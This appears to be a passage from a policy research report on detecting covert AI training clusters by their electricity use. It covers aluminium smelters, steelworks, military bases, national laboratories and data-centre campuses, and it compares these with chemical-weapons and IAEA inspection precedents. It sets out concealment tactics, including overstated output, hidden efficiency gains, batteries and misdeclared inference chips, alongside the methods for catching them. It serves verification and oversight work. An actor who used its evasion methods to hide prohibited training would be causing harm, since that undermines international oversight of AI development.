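A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year at 14 MWh per tonne, including everything on the site, uses 7 million MWh a year, an average of 800 MW. If the inspector's figures for output and for specific energy consumption (electricity per tonne) each have a standard error of 2%, and the two errors are independent, they combine to 2.8%, and the residual is uncertain by about 23 MW.

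Detection of a hidden 50 MW cluster would then be doubtful, because 50 MW is 2.2 times the uncertainty, and a smelter with no hidden cluster would produce a residual that large about once in 70 tests. A 150 MW cluster would be clearly detectable, at more than six times the uncertainty. At the usual threshold of three times the uncertainty, the smallest detectable load is 68 MW.

This detection limit is much higher than the 7 to 10 MW calculated earlier for a 500 MW smelter, because that estimate allowed for only 1% bias. Here both errors probably persist from month to month, so comparing the plant with its own past helps more than using longer records. If the inspector has no plant-specific data, only an industry average that could be wrong by 5%, the limit rises to about 130 MW.

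The limit also grows with the host:

| Smelter | Expected load | Uncertainty of residual | Smallest detectable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Inner Mongolian plant, 350,000 tonnes | 530 MW | 15 MW | 45 MW |
| Worked example, 500,000 tonnes | 800 MW | 23 MW | 68 MW |
| Dylan Patel's mill, about 3.3 million tonnes | 5,000 MW | 140 MW | 420 MW |

Even at Patel's mill, a gigawatt would stand out if the inspector knew the true output.

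A concealer could also free power for a cluster by making the smelter more efficient. If the 500,000-tonne smelter rebuilt its cells and cut its real consumption from 14 to 13.3 MWh per tonne, but kept declaring 14, a cluster could use the 40 MW saved without changing the site's total load or output, and the accounts would look normal. To catch this, the inspector has to know what kind of cells the plant runs and at what voltage.

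China already audits specific energy consumption, for reasons unrelated to computing. The central government set a threshold for aluminium smelters of 13,650 kWh per tonne, falling to 13,300 kWh from 2025, in a notice that 广东省发展改革委 (2021), Guangdong province's planning agency, passed on to local officials. For every 20 kWh per tonne above the threshold, a smelter pays an extra 0.01 yuan on each kilowatt-hour it uses to make liquid aluminium.

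This would be ruinous for a firm that passed off computing as smelting. A 50 MW cluster would add 876 kWh to the apparent electricity use for each of the 500,000 tonnes. A smelter exactly at the threshold would move 44 steps above it and pay an extra 0.44 yuan per kilowatt-hour, before any adjustment for clean energy. The average smelter paid only 0.393 yuan per kilowatt-hour in October 2025, according to 马 and 张's review of the industry's year, *2025 年电解铝行业运行研究报告* (2025). The firm's electricity bill would more than double, rising by around 3 billion yuan a year.

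However, the surcharge gives every inefficient smelter a reason to overstate its tonnage or to record smelting power under another heading, and a smelter with a cluster would do the same. A government that was itself hiding the cluster could waive the charge.

### Testing the declared tonnage

To hide 150 MW in its records, the smelter has to claim that it used the power to make metal. It could overstate its output. At 14 MWh per tonne, 150 MW for a year is enough for about 94,000 extra tonnes, or 19% of the plant's real output, and 50 MW is enough for 31,000 tonnes, or 6%. Alternatively, it could report its true tonnage, but to hide 150 MW it would then have to declare a consumption of 16.6 MWh per tonne, which is closer to China's average in 1983 than to its average in 2022.

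A smelter that reports metal it didn't make must also invent the inputs and customers for it, but the first check is whether the plant could have made that much at all. *Carbon Anode in Carbon History* describes 400,000 amperes as quite normal for new cells. By Faraday's law, one such cell makes about 1,100 tonnes a year at 94% current efficiency, so 500,000 tonnes takes about 450 cells and the extra 94,000 tonnes would take another 85. An analyst can measure the length of the potline buildings in satellite images and estimate how many cells fit inside.

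A plant already running at full capacity can't make 19% more metal by raising the current, because the cells would overheat. *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (2025) explains that too much heat melts the layer of frozen bath that protects the cell walls. Chinese smelters also have little idle capacity that could explain extra output. 马 and 张 put built capacity at 45.16 million tonnes in October 2025, with 43.48 million tonnes in operation. However, AlCircle's *NBS* reports that China's output in 2025 exceeded the national capacity cap of 45 million tonnes, which suggests that some plants ran above their nominal capacity. A false claim of 6% extra output might therefore be believed, although a claim of 19% would not.

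**Alumina.** A smelter needs about 1.9 tonnes of alumina per tonne of aluminium, according to the metals consultancy CRU's *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025). The chemical formula gives nearly the same ratio, so a smelter could hardly dispute it. Making the missing 94,000 tonnes of aluminium would take 178,000 tonnes of alumina, or about 490 tonnes a day on top of the 2,600 the smelter really uses. That is roughly 16 more 30-tonne lorry loads a day. Occasional satellite images would probably miss the difference, but weighbridge or railway records would show it over a few months, once the inspector has allowed for changes in the stockpile.

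A refinery needs about 2.5 tonnes of bauxite per tonne of alumina, so the false figure also implies another 446,000 tonnes of ore that somebody has to account for. CRU's figures imply that China mines well under half the bauxite its smelters need. The countries that export the rest keep their own shipping records, but these help only if the inspector can trace ore to a particular refinery and smelter, because 446,000 tonnes is about 0.2% of the roughly 200 million tonnes that Chinese aluminium requires each year.

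**Anodes.** Smelting a tonne of aluminium consumes about 415 kg of carbon anode, according to *Embedding Reservoirs in Industrial Models to Exploit their Flexibility* (2021), so the false metal would need 39,000 tonnes of anodes. If the smelter bakes its own, the inspector has to check deliveries of petroleum coke and pitch instead. Anodes are a useful second check because a coke supplier may not cooperate with the concealer even if an alumina refinery does.

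**Shipments and sales.** The smelter would have to show sales of 94,000 tonnes it never made. SunSirs gives the average Shanghai futures price for the first half of 2025 as 20,226 yuan a tonne, so the false revenue would be 1.9 billion yuan a year, with invoices and tax to match.

Counting ingots on railway wagons works less well in China because smelters there sell much of their aluminum as liquid metal. SMM's *Off-Season Combined With High Aluminum Prices, Proportion of Liquid Aluminum Declined* (2025) puts the share at 76.5% of output in December 2025. Trucks can carry the liquid metal in closed crucibles to an alloy plant next door, perhaps under the same owner, without crossing a public road. An inspector then has to reconcile the records of both plants together and trace the metal to the first buyer with no stake in the deception.

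An aluminium smelter can emit perfluorocarbons during anode effects, which are upsets that occur when too little alumina is dissolved in a cell's bath, according to the International Aluminium Institute. Few other industries emit these gases, so a fresh plume downwind of a smelter is good evidence that at least some cells are running. It is poor evidence of tonnage, because emissions depend on how often anode effects occur, and a well-run potline may emit very little. Air sampling could expose an idle smelter whose operator claims it is running, but it could not distinguish an output of 500,000 tonnes from one of 406,000.

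The best check on a smelter's output is to measure the potline current, which requires access to the site. Every cell in a potline carries the same current, so one sealed current sensor and a count of the working cells are enough to calculate the tonnage, after accounting for current efficiency. This efficiency varies slightly, and *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (2026) models it as falling when changes in power disturb the cell's temperature.

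Metering the rectifiers is better still because it doesn't require knowing the tonnage. Subtracting their input from the site's total leaves only the power used by the auxiliaries, the casting shop and the anode plant. At the 500,000-tonne smelter this remainder might be 50 to 100 MW, so even a 50 MW cluster would raise it by at least half.

### Replacing production and adding to it

The table applies the concealer's two options, replacement and addition, to a 150 MW cluster at the 500,000-tonne smelter.

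| | No cluster | Cluster replaces production | Cluster adds to full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output, tonnes a year | 500,000 | 406,000 | 500,000 |
| Site load | 800 MW | 800 MW | 950 MW |
| MWh per real tonne | 14.0 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| Output it must declare to show 14 MWh | 500,000 | 500,000 | 594,000 |

If the cluster replaces some of the smelting, the declared 500,000 tonnes still matches what the plant has always made, and estimating the number of cells from the length of the buildings would not reveal the change. But actual alumina deliveries and metal shipments fall by 19%. Part or all of a potline also goes cold, which may be visible from above.

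Replacing the lost metal would cost little compared with the computers. At SunSirs's London price for early 2025, $2,546 a tonne, the metal would have sold for about $240 million a year, and the smelter would also save on alumina and anodes. The 111,000 H100s that 150 MW can run would cost around $3.5 billion at the price in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The Chinese government's energy-saving plan for the aluminium industry, *电解铝行业节能降碳专项行动计划*, also requires companies that retire smelting capacity to remove its power equipment, seal the cells and demolish them by a deadline. A formally retired potline that still draws power is therefore suspicious in itself, so someone hiding a cluster would more likely keep reporting the line as working.

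If the cluster's load is added to the smelter's normal load, the materials all match the real output, but the extra 150 MW shows up in any honest comparison with the previous year. The total load may also exceed what the substation can carry or what the supply contract allows. If the smelter claims more metal to explain the rise, it needs 85 cells it doesn't have. A new potline could explain the increase, so inspectors should look hardest at smelters that have recently expanded.

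Some smelters deliberately vary their power to help the grid, which allows another test. The German company TRIMET has tried this by raising and lowering its potline current by set percentages, according to *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells*. Lowering the current also lowers the voltage lost to resistance, so power falls faster than current. With the voltages given earlier, a 10% cut in current reduces the cells' power by about 15%. At the smelter without a cluster, the load should drop by about 115 MW. If computing has replaced 150 MW of smelting, the load drops by only about 94 MW, unless the operator throttles the chips too. The test needs care because operators also move the anodes up and down during these changes, which alters the resistance.

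### Electric-arc steelworks

An electric-arc furnace melts scrap steel with an arc between carbon electrodes and the metal. It needs far less electricity per tonne than an aluminium cell because it mostly melts existing metal. If the furnace uses 0.45 MWh per tonne, and rolling, fume extraction and everything else use another 0.15 MWh, a works that makes 800,000 tonnes a year averages about 55 MW.

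The specific energy consumption of steel is harder to estimate because it depends on the scrap, on how much gas and oxygen the furnace uses, and on whether the operator adds molten iron. If specific consumption is uncertain by 10% and output by 2%, the residual is uncertain by 5.6 MW and the smallest detectable load is about 17 MW. That is a much larger percentage of the plant's power use than at the smelter, but a quarter as many megawatts, because the steelworks is so much smaller.

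A steelworks would also have to inflate its production figures by much more than a smelter would. To hide 50 MW, a smelter would have to claim an extra 31,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, while a steelworks would have to claim an extra 730,000 tonnes of steel. That would nearly double the steelworks' real output, and it would have to account for a similar weight of incoming scrap. To hide 150 MW, it would have to claim an extra 2.2 million tonnes.

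The pattern of electricity use gives a second, independent test. Suppose the furnace melts 100 tonnes every hour, drawing 60 MW for 45 minutes and then nothing for 15 minutes while the crew pours the steel and loads more scrap. It completes 8,000 melts a year and is idle for the other 760 hours because of maintenance and breakdowns. Suppose also that the rest of the works draws 15 MW during production and 5 MW during stoppages.

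| | Melting | Between melts | Stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 75 MW | 15 MW | 5 MW |
| Works with a 50 MW cluster | 125 MW | 65 MW | 55 MW |

Readings taken while the furnace is stopped are the most useful, because the inspector can ask why an idle plant is drawing 55 MW without knowing how much steel it made or how good the scrap was. A revenue meter that averages over 15 minutes will blur the gaps between melts, but it will record a day of maintenance clearly. The arc's fluctuations may mask the second-by-second pattern of training while the furnace is running, but not while it is stopped.

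To pass this test, the operator would have to switch off the cluster whenever the furnace stops for maintenance, losing almost 9% of its computing time. Batteries could power the cluster between melts, since 50 MW for 15 minutes is only 12.5 MWh. A full day's shutdown would take 1,200 MWh, and a battery of that size is itself a large installation. Inspectors can't use this test on a smelter, because its cells have to stay hot and its load never falls to a known minimum.

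None of this carries over directly to steelworks built around blast furnaces. They make iron with coke and often burn their own waste gases to generate electricity, so the grid meter covers only part of what they use.

### China's hidden induction furnaces

China's official production statistics missed most of the output of a huge branch of steelmaking. For years, small mills melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal with a changing magnetic field, and cast it into cheap construction steel known as *ditiaogang*. The furnaces did little to remove impurities, and the government had long banned the product. It ordered the mills to close by the end of June 2017 and later reported that about 140 million tonnes of annual capacity had been shut down.

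If the mills ran at half their capacity and used 0.6 MWh per tonne, they drew about 4,800 MW on average, as much as nearly a hundred 50 MW clusters. It is unclear how much electricity records helped officials find the mills, so the case should not count as a success for the method. The mills could buy their power openly as industrial customers, so the electricity supplied may have matched the electricity billed. Their electricity use did not match their declared steel output, but this would have been obvious only to someone who compared the two plant by plant.

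That mismatch has the same sign as the one a cluster causes. A works that secretly makes 500,000 tonnes of steel a year uses about 34 MW that its declared output can't explain. Flagging steelworks with large positive residuals will catch tax evaders and illegal mills as well as clusters, and probably many more of the first two. Tracking scrap going in and steel coming out would distinguish hidden steelmaking from a training cluster, which uses no scrap and makes no steel.

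The case also suggests that a large industrial operation can stay out of the statistics even when many people know about it. Neighbours, scrap dealers and builders all dealt with these mills. Local governments had jobs and revenue to protect, which may explain why the mills stayed open for so long despite being widely known.

### Smelters sold for data centres

Companies are already openly moving computers into smelter sites, because a closed smelter comes with a large grid connection. S&P Global (2026) reports that the United States had 25 working primary smelters in 2000 and has four today. Power prices make it hard to reopen the others. S&P Global quotes Alcoa's chief financial officer as saying that the company looks for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centres pay more than $100.

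The clearest example is Hawesville, Kentucky, where Century Aluminum shut a smelter in 2022. In February 2026, the company announced the sale of the site to TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centres (Century Aluminum, *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus*, 2026). Century kept a minority stake. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the buyer gets high-voltage lines, a live substation and about 480 MW of available power, and that nobody has yet named the AI companies that might use it. At 1.35 kW each, 480 MW would power about 356,000 H100s, nearly enough for a training run of 10^27 operations in 90 days.

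More sales are likely. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported in April that Alcoa was in advanced talks to sell its Massena East site in New York to the Bitcoin mining firm NYDIG, and that it had been trying to sell ten former smelter sites in all.

These sales support the engineering part of Dylan Patel's idea, that a smelter's power supply suits a data centre. They provide little evidence about secrecy, since the companies announced them to investors. An unsold idle smelter is more worrying. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) still described Hawesville as "temporarily shut down" two years after it closed, and reported no change in national smelting capacity. The owner of such a plant could announce a restart, and its neighbours and utility would expect the load to return.

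Restarting a smelter takes alumina, anodes and a large workforce, so a claimed restart without deliveries would be easy to spot. There are also few enough former smelters that a government could list them all and check whether each site is drawing power. A Bitcoin mine on the site would complicate this check, because it gives the owner a legitimate reason to draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock without producing metal.

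## Military bases and national laboratories as sites for large computing

Most military bases use little electricity, so a training cluster would make up a large part of a base's total and might need a new power line. A base would otherwise seem a good place to hide one, because its guards keep visitors away and its staff can go to prison for talking about their work. It also makes nothing that an inspector could weigh, whereas a smelter has to account for the alumina coming in and the metal going out.

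### The ordinary load

A military base uses electricity for much the same things as a town, such as houses, offices, workshops and perhaps a hospital. The Air Force Office of Energy Assurance counts 177 installations in the US Department of the Air Force and gives their total energy use as 56 million MBtu. If that total covers one year and is in millions of British thermal units, the average is 10.6 MW per installation. The total appears to include heating fuel, so the average electrical load would be smaller.

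The largest Army bases use several times as much. Fort Bragg in North Carolina could draw up to 78 MW without penalty under its contract, according to the trade magazine Buildings (2001). That figure is old, and it is a limit on peak demand, so the average must have been lower. The calculations below assume that a large base averages 40 MW.

National laboratories can use more power because some run particle accelerators or supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, raised the supply to its main computing centre from 45 to 85 MW in 2022. The table shows how much clusters of three sizes would add to the power use of each kind of host, with the smelter from the previous section for comparison.

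| Host | Its load | 10 MW cluster adds | 50 MW cluster adds | 150 MW cluster adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Air Force installation, all energy | 10.6 MW | 94% | 470% | 1,400% |
| Large base, assumed average | 40 MW | 25% | 125% | 375% |
| Fort Bragg, contracted maximum in 2001 | 78 MW | 13% | 64% | 190% |
| Livermore computing centre, full capacity | 85 MW | 12% | 59% | 180% |
| Smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year | 800 MW | 1% | 6% | 19% |

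For an American base, an analyst can start with the Department of Defense's *Annual Energy Performance, Resilience, and Readiness (AEPRR) Report* to Congress. For a foreign base, the analyst may have to estimate the load from the buildings' floor area. Air Force figures work out to about 3.7 MW per 100,000 square metres, counting all forms of energy. A base with less air conditioning would use less.

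An analyst can predict a base's load from the weather, since a base has no product to measure. At Fort Hood in Texas, demand peaks with air conditioning in summer and heating in winter, according to the U.S. Army's *Readiness exercise tests Fort Hood's energy resilience*. Suppose that predictions from temperature and day of the week leave 2 MW of scatter at the 40 MW base, with a possible bias of another 2 MW. By the rule used for the smelter, the analyst could then detect an 8 MW cluster from one day's reading. If ninety days of readings carried as much information as ten independent days, the limit would fall to about 4 MW. Mild spring nights are the best time to look, because the base needs little heating or cooling while the cluster still draws its usual power.

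Some bases have large loads of their own. Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee tests aircraft and engines in wind tunnels, and the motors for its largest tunnels total more than 200,000 horsepower, or about 150 MW. A grid connection built for those motors could supply a cluster without new lines. However, wind tunnels run for only a few hours at a time, so a draw of 150 MW all night for three months would be hard to explain as wind tunnel testing.

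### Measurements from outside the fence

The power line to a base usually crosses land that the base does not control, and anyone who can see it can estimate how much it could carry. The power in a three-phase line, the usual kind, depends on its voltage and current:

*Megawatts = 1.73 × kilovolts × amperes × power factor ÷ 1,000*

An observer can estimate how much power a line can deliver by judging its voltage from the length of the insulators and its maximum current from the thickness of the wires. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reports a 69 kV line at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. If such a line can carry 600 amperes, it can deliver about 72 MW to a modern computing site, where the power factor (the share of the current that does useful work) is close to 1. A 10 MW cluster needs 84 amperes and would probably fit. A 50 MW cluster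 needs 418 amperes and would fit only if the depot itself used little power. A 150 MW cluster needs 1,255 amperes, so the depot would have to get heavier wires, another line or a higher voltage, and satellite images can show most of that work.

An observer near the line can also measure the current without touching anything, from the magnetic field around the wires. For three wires side by side, the field some distance away is roughly:

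*Microteslas = 0.35 × amperes × metres between wires ÷ (metres to the line)²*

With wires 3 metres apart and a sensor 15 metres away, the 10 MW cluster adds about 0.4 microteslas to the magnetic field and the 50 MW cluster adds about 2. A good handheld meter can detect a few hundredths of a microtesla. Knowing the distance to the wires is harder, because they sag as they warm up. If the line hangs a metre closer than the observer thinks, the power estimate will be 15% too high, which is 6 MW on a line carrying 40 MW. Measuring the height of the wires with a laser when taking the reading removes most of this error. The observer still has to stand near the line, which a foreign inspector can't do without the host's permission or considerable risk.

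A sealed meter at the substation is much better, and many substations are outside the base they serve. If the meter and its instrument transformers have a combined error of 0.6%, the reading for a 90 MW load would be off by about 0.5 MW. The host government would have to let inspectors install the meter, but it would not have to admit them to the base or let them see anything secret. The meter would measure only grid power, because power from reactors and turbines inside the fence would bypass it.

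A military commander could attribute an extra 50 MW of demand to a radar, a laser or a codebreaking centre and refuse to say more. A smelter manager who gave an equally vague answer would still have to explain why the plant produced too little aluminium for the electricity it used.

### Declared government computing

Someone hiding a cluster would do better to put it where the government already runs large computers. According to the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, three machines at American national laboratories draw about 25 MW (Frontier at Oak Ridge), 30 MW (El Capitan at Livermore) and 39 MW (Aurora at Argonne). A second machine of similar size in the same computing centre might attract little attention.

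The laboratory may not need a second machine. El Capitan has 44,544 processors, each with nearly the same peak speed as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Running at 35% of its peak speed, El Capitan could perform 10^26 operations in about 76 days. Livermore already runs the machine day and night, so the training would hardly change the laboratory's electricity use. Power measurements would not reveal this violation unless they were detailed enough to distinguish training from a nuclear weapons simulation.

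Newer government machines will be larger. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned system at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would draw 200 MW if each chip used 2,000 watts, Dylan Patel's figure for the generation after the H100.

The Department of Energy also owns two former uranium enrichment plants, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky, that have far more grid capacity than they now use. Both used gaseous diffusion, an old process that required enormous amounts of electricity. The federal energy regulator, FERC (2020), put the capacity of Portsmouth's two 345 kV switchyards at about 2,200 MW, though the department has removed one of them. The Department of Energy (2020) also noted a "significant reduction" in the site's power needs.

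A public federal tender, republished by SAM Daily (2016), gives a rough idea of how much power Portsmouth still used. The government sought 572 million kWh for the site, an average of 65 MW if the contract lasted one year or 13 MW if it lasted five. Either way, the site was using a few per cent of what its old connection could carry, and 150 MW of computing might have fitted without a new line to the site. Such sites are the main exception to the argument that the grid connection would expose a cluster.

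Within the site, the extra load would still be concentrated. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (2019), a local development group, describes 24 overhead feeders at Portsmouth that can each carry about 12 MW. A 10 MW cluster would use most of one feeder's capacity, a 50 MW cluster would need at least five feeders, and a 150 MW cluster would need at least thirteen. An inspector with a meter on each feeder would know which buildings to visit.

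Both sites are now getting openly declared data centres. At Portsmouth, a Department of Energy fact sheet describes plans for 10 GW on federal land leased to an affiliate of the developer SB Energy. In October, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would lease the campus, which would grow to about 8 GW over five years. Even the old connection could not carry that much, so AEP Transmission's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* plans several new lines and larger substations. Someone trying to hide a cluster could not build at this scale without a utility publishing similar plans or a satellite photographing the towers.

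The 1.8 GW Paducah campus would have 2 GW of new gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). When the department announced the project in July, the state regulator had not yet approved the power agreement, and construction was due to finish in 2031. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* quotes the developers as promising 1.8 GW of utility capacity but only "over 1.2 GW" of computing. If cooling and other overheads added 15% to 1.2 GW, the campus would draw 1.38 GW and leave as much as 420 MW of its connection unused. Most of that gap is probably there to cover hot afternoons and provide spare capacity, but a 150 MW cluster would fit inside it, so an inspector should ask for the actual load before accepting the rated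 capacity as an explanation.

Projects at the department's other sites are less advanced. The contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of generation at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, as MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reported in July 2026. The department also invited proposals for Oak Ridge, but by August it was not accepting them, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It sought applications for Idaho National Laboratory by November 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, which does not give the project's size.

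**Army and Air Force land.** The most advanced military project is at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that the Army hopes to have about 100 MW of computing there by the end of 2027 and says the site would need 3 GW by 2029. The local utility has only 2.9 GW of generation for its entire service area. At the time, the utility had not received a formal request for service, and the investment firm Carlyle was still negotiating its agreement with the Army.

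The 3 GW figure looks more like an ambition than a plan. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn puts the expected investment at about $2 billion. At the price in Scher and colleagues' draft, that would buy around 64,000 H100s, which draw 86 MW, leaving nothing for buildings. Wallstreetcn gives a similar sum for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the developer CyrusOne is due to start operating in the 2029 financial year.

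Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss data centre commercially, while the military would have a more secure part. An inspector might get full access to the commercial halls and none to the military ones. Separate meters on the two parts would at least show how much computing the inspector could not examine.

In November 2026 the Army invited bids for power plants, with optional data centres, at nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Blue Grass among them. *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that bids are due in January 2027 and that, for the data centres, the Army most wants buildings that can handle classified work. Each developer must complete an environmental review before signing a lease, which may put the project's size on record.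 But some of the bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, so state and local regulators may have little say over the projects and hold fewer records of them.

The Air Force has sought developers for Arnold, Edwards, Davis-Monthan and Robins, among other bases, and later for three in Alaska. Wallstreetcn reported in August that most of the newer military sites had no contracts. The Pentagon has asked for another $30 billion for very large data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). If it spent all of that on H100s, they would draw about 1,300 MW. Ordinary bases draw little power, which helps an inspector notice a large cluster. This will help less as the military completes more of these projects, because hundreds of megawatts of secret but permitted computing could become normal on bases.

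### Chinese sites

China's nearest equivalents are its national supercomputing centres and its nuclear weapons laboratories around Mianyang, in Sichuan. The TOP500 list gives 18.5 MW for Tianhe-2A in Guangzhou, which a military university built, and 15.4 MW for Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. Chinese centres later stopped submitting their fastest machines to the list. Outside estimates put one of these, Sunway OceanLight, at about 35 MW, similar to the American machines.

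Much less is public about the weapons laboratories and military bases. Reuters reported in January 2025 that American researchers had used satellite images to identify what looked like a large laser-fusion laboratory at Mianyang. Such images can show the building and its substation, but not how much power it is using. The Chinese military doesn't appear to publish an equivalent of the Pentagon's energy report. China also ran gaseous diffusion plants at Lanzhou and Heping, and an analyst should check whether heavy power lines still reach them.

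### Getting inspectors inside

Interviewing staff may reveal less at a military base than at many other sites, because a base can choose people with security clearances and punish those who talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among its main methods for finding hidden data centres, but cautions that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If a base's electricity record gives grounds for suspicion, inspectors will probably have to enter the site.

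The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for entering secret sites. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land in the country. It must bring them to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108 hours of landing. While they wait, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles within limits and take samples along the perimeter. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

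Once inspectors are inside, managed-access rules let the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter, rather than all of them. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

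These rules would suit a search for a training cluster fairly well. The 37,000 H100s in a 50 MW cluster would fill about 4,600 servers, weighing some 600 tonnes in total. To clear them out in the day or so between the notice and the start of exit monitoring, the host would have to remove about 190 servers an hour. The transformers, cables and cooling pipes would still be there. Logging off the computers would protect military data, but it would also stop the training, and a sealed meter at the substation would record the drop in load.

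Choosing buildings to inspect at random would work badly on its own. If a base has 400 buildings and the cluster is in one of them, inspectors who choose 40 will miss it nine times out of ten. Readings from the base's internal feeders would reduce the search to a few buildings. The inspectors could then check something narrow, such as whether a building has equipment that can supply more than 1 MW of computing, without looking at a screen or learning what the computers do. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet.

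No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so it is uncertain how well such inspections would work. Governments may fear damaging relations, revealing their intelligence sources or finding nothing.

The dispute over Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, shows how long a host can delay when it has not accepted rules like these. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there around 2000 for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Its inspectors had visited other buildings at Parchin in 2005 and found nothing of concern. In early 2012 they asked to see the building they believed housed the chamber, but Iran refused. Satellite images then showed crews demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt around it.

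Iran agreed to a compromise in July 2015. That September, Iranian technicians took samples at places the IAEA had chosen while cameras recorded them, and the agency's head briefly entered the empty building. Critics said letting Iran handle its own samples set a bad precedent, while the agency insisted the procedure met its standards. In December, the agency reported finding two particles of processed uranium, too few to be conclusive. It did not accept Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, and it concluded that the work done at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

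A similar delay would be worse for an AI agreement. In the three and a half years between the IAEA's request and its visit, a cluster could complete 14 training runs of 90 days each. Computing also leaves no residue like uranium dust, so floor samples would be useless once the host had removed the chips and copied the trained model elsewhere. The substation's load record would survive if inspectors had installed their own meter before the dispute began and the meter had kept sending its readings abroad.

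## Existing data-centre campuses, and telling training from other computing

The operator of an AI data-centre campus can break a training limit without adding chips. It can declare its chips for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) and then use some of the chips for a forbidden training run. As at Livermore, the training would hardly change the site's power use, and a campus makes no product whose output could be checked against its electricity use.

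The violation could also be quick. A 1,000 MW campus can run about 740,000 H100s at 1.35 kW each. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 5% of them for 90 days, or all of them for four and a half days.

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to account for all the computing at known data centres, as a separate job from searching for hidden sites. Inspectors would start with little information. Epoch AI says in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the computers in a finished data centre.

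### Spare capacity on a 1,000 MW campus

The operator could also add load, because a campus may use much less power than its grid connection allows. Contracted capacity is the most power the connection allows, installed capacity is the most the equipment on site could draw, and used capacity is what that equipment actually draws.

The best published comparison of approved and actual power use comes from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. According to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, from lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's figures, large customers had approval to draw 9,042 MW in March 2026, but ERCOT had observed 3,883 MW in operation, or 43%. At that ratio, a campus approved for 1,000 MW would use 430 MW, leaving enough for eleven 50 MW clusters in the remaining 570 MW.

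The 43% is a rough guide at best. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating project at the highest load it has ever drawn, so average use must be lower and the gap wider. But the figures cover all kinds of large customer, and much of the gap belongs to projects that have permission to start but haven't. FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026) describes a campus partway through construction, where the new load equals a third of the planned 1.2 GW. A finished campus would have less unused capacity. The earlier estimate for the planned Paducah campus was 1.38 GW of use on a 1.8 GW connection.

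| Ratio taken from | Used by a 1,000 MW campus | Unused |
|---|---|---|
| Texas campus under construction, if the new load is its only load | 330 MW | 670 MW |
| All large Texas customers with approval, March 2026 | 430 MW | 570 MW |
| Planned Paducah campus when finished | 770 MW | 230 MW |

A 150 MW cluster fits within the gap in every row. How well it could hide depends on whether it uses capacity that is installed but idle, which requires no new equipment, or capacity that is contracted but not installed. For the latter, the operator has to bring in chips, transformers and cooling equipment, although those deliveries would look normal on a campus under construction.

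Idle chips still draw some power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip that draws about 370 watts when busy. If a whole cluster behaved like that chip, one that draws 50 MW when busy would draw roughly 8 to 13 MW when idle, so putting it to work would add only about 40 MW.

An analyst would struggle to notice a training cluster added to an existing data-centre campus. The campus's normal load depends on how many people use its models and how fast the operator installs chips, and both can change within weeks. If the analyst could predict a 430 MW load to within 10%, the uncertainty would be 43 MW. The smallest detectable addition is three times the uncertainty, or about 130 MW, compared with 68 MW at the 800 MW smelter.

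The amount of power drawn is a better signal on a campus that claims to do only ordinary computing, such as web hosting. Epoch AI puts a common non-AI server rack at 10 kW and a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips at more than 100 kW. A 50 MW cluster therefore fits in about 500 racks, while ordinary servers drawing the same power would fill 5,000. A meter on each row of racks would show which rows drew ten times as much as ordinary servers would, but this wouldn't distinguish one row from another on a declared AI campus, where every row draws that much.

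### Energy and the amount of computing

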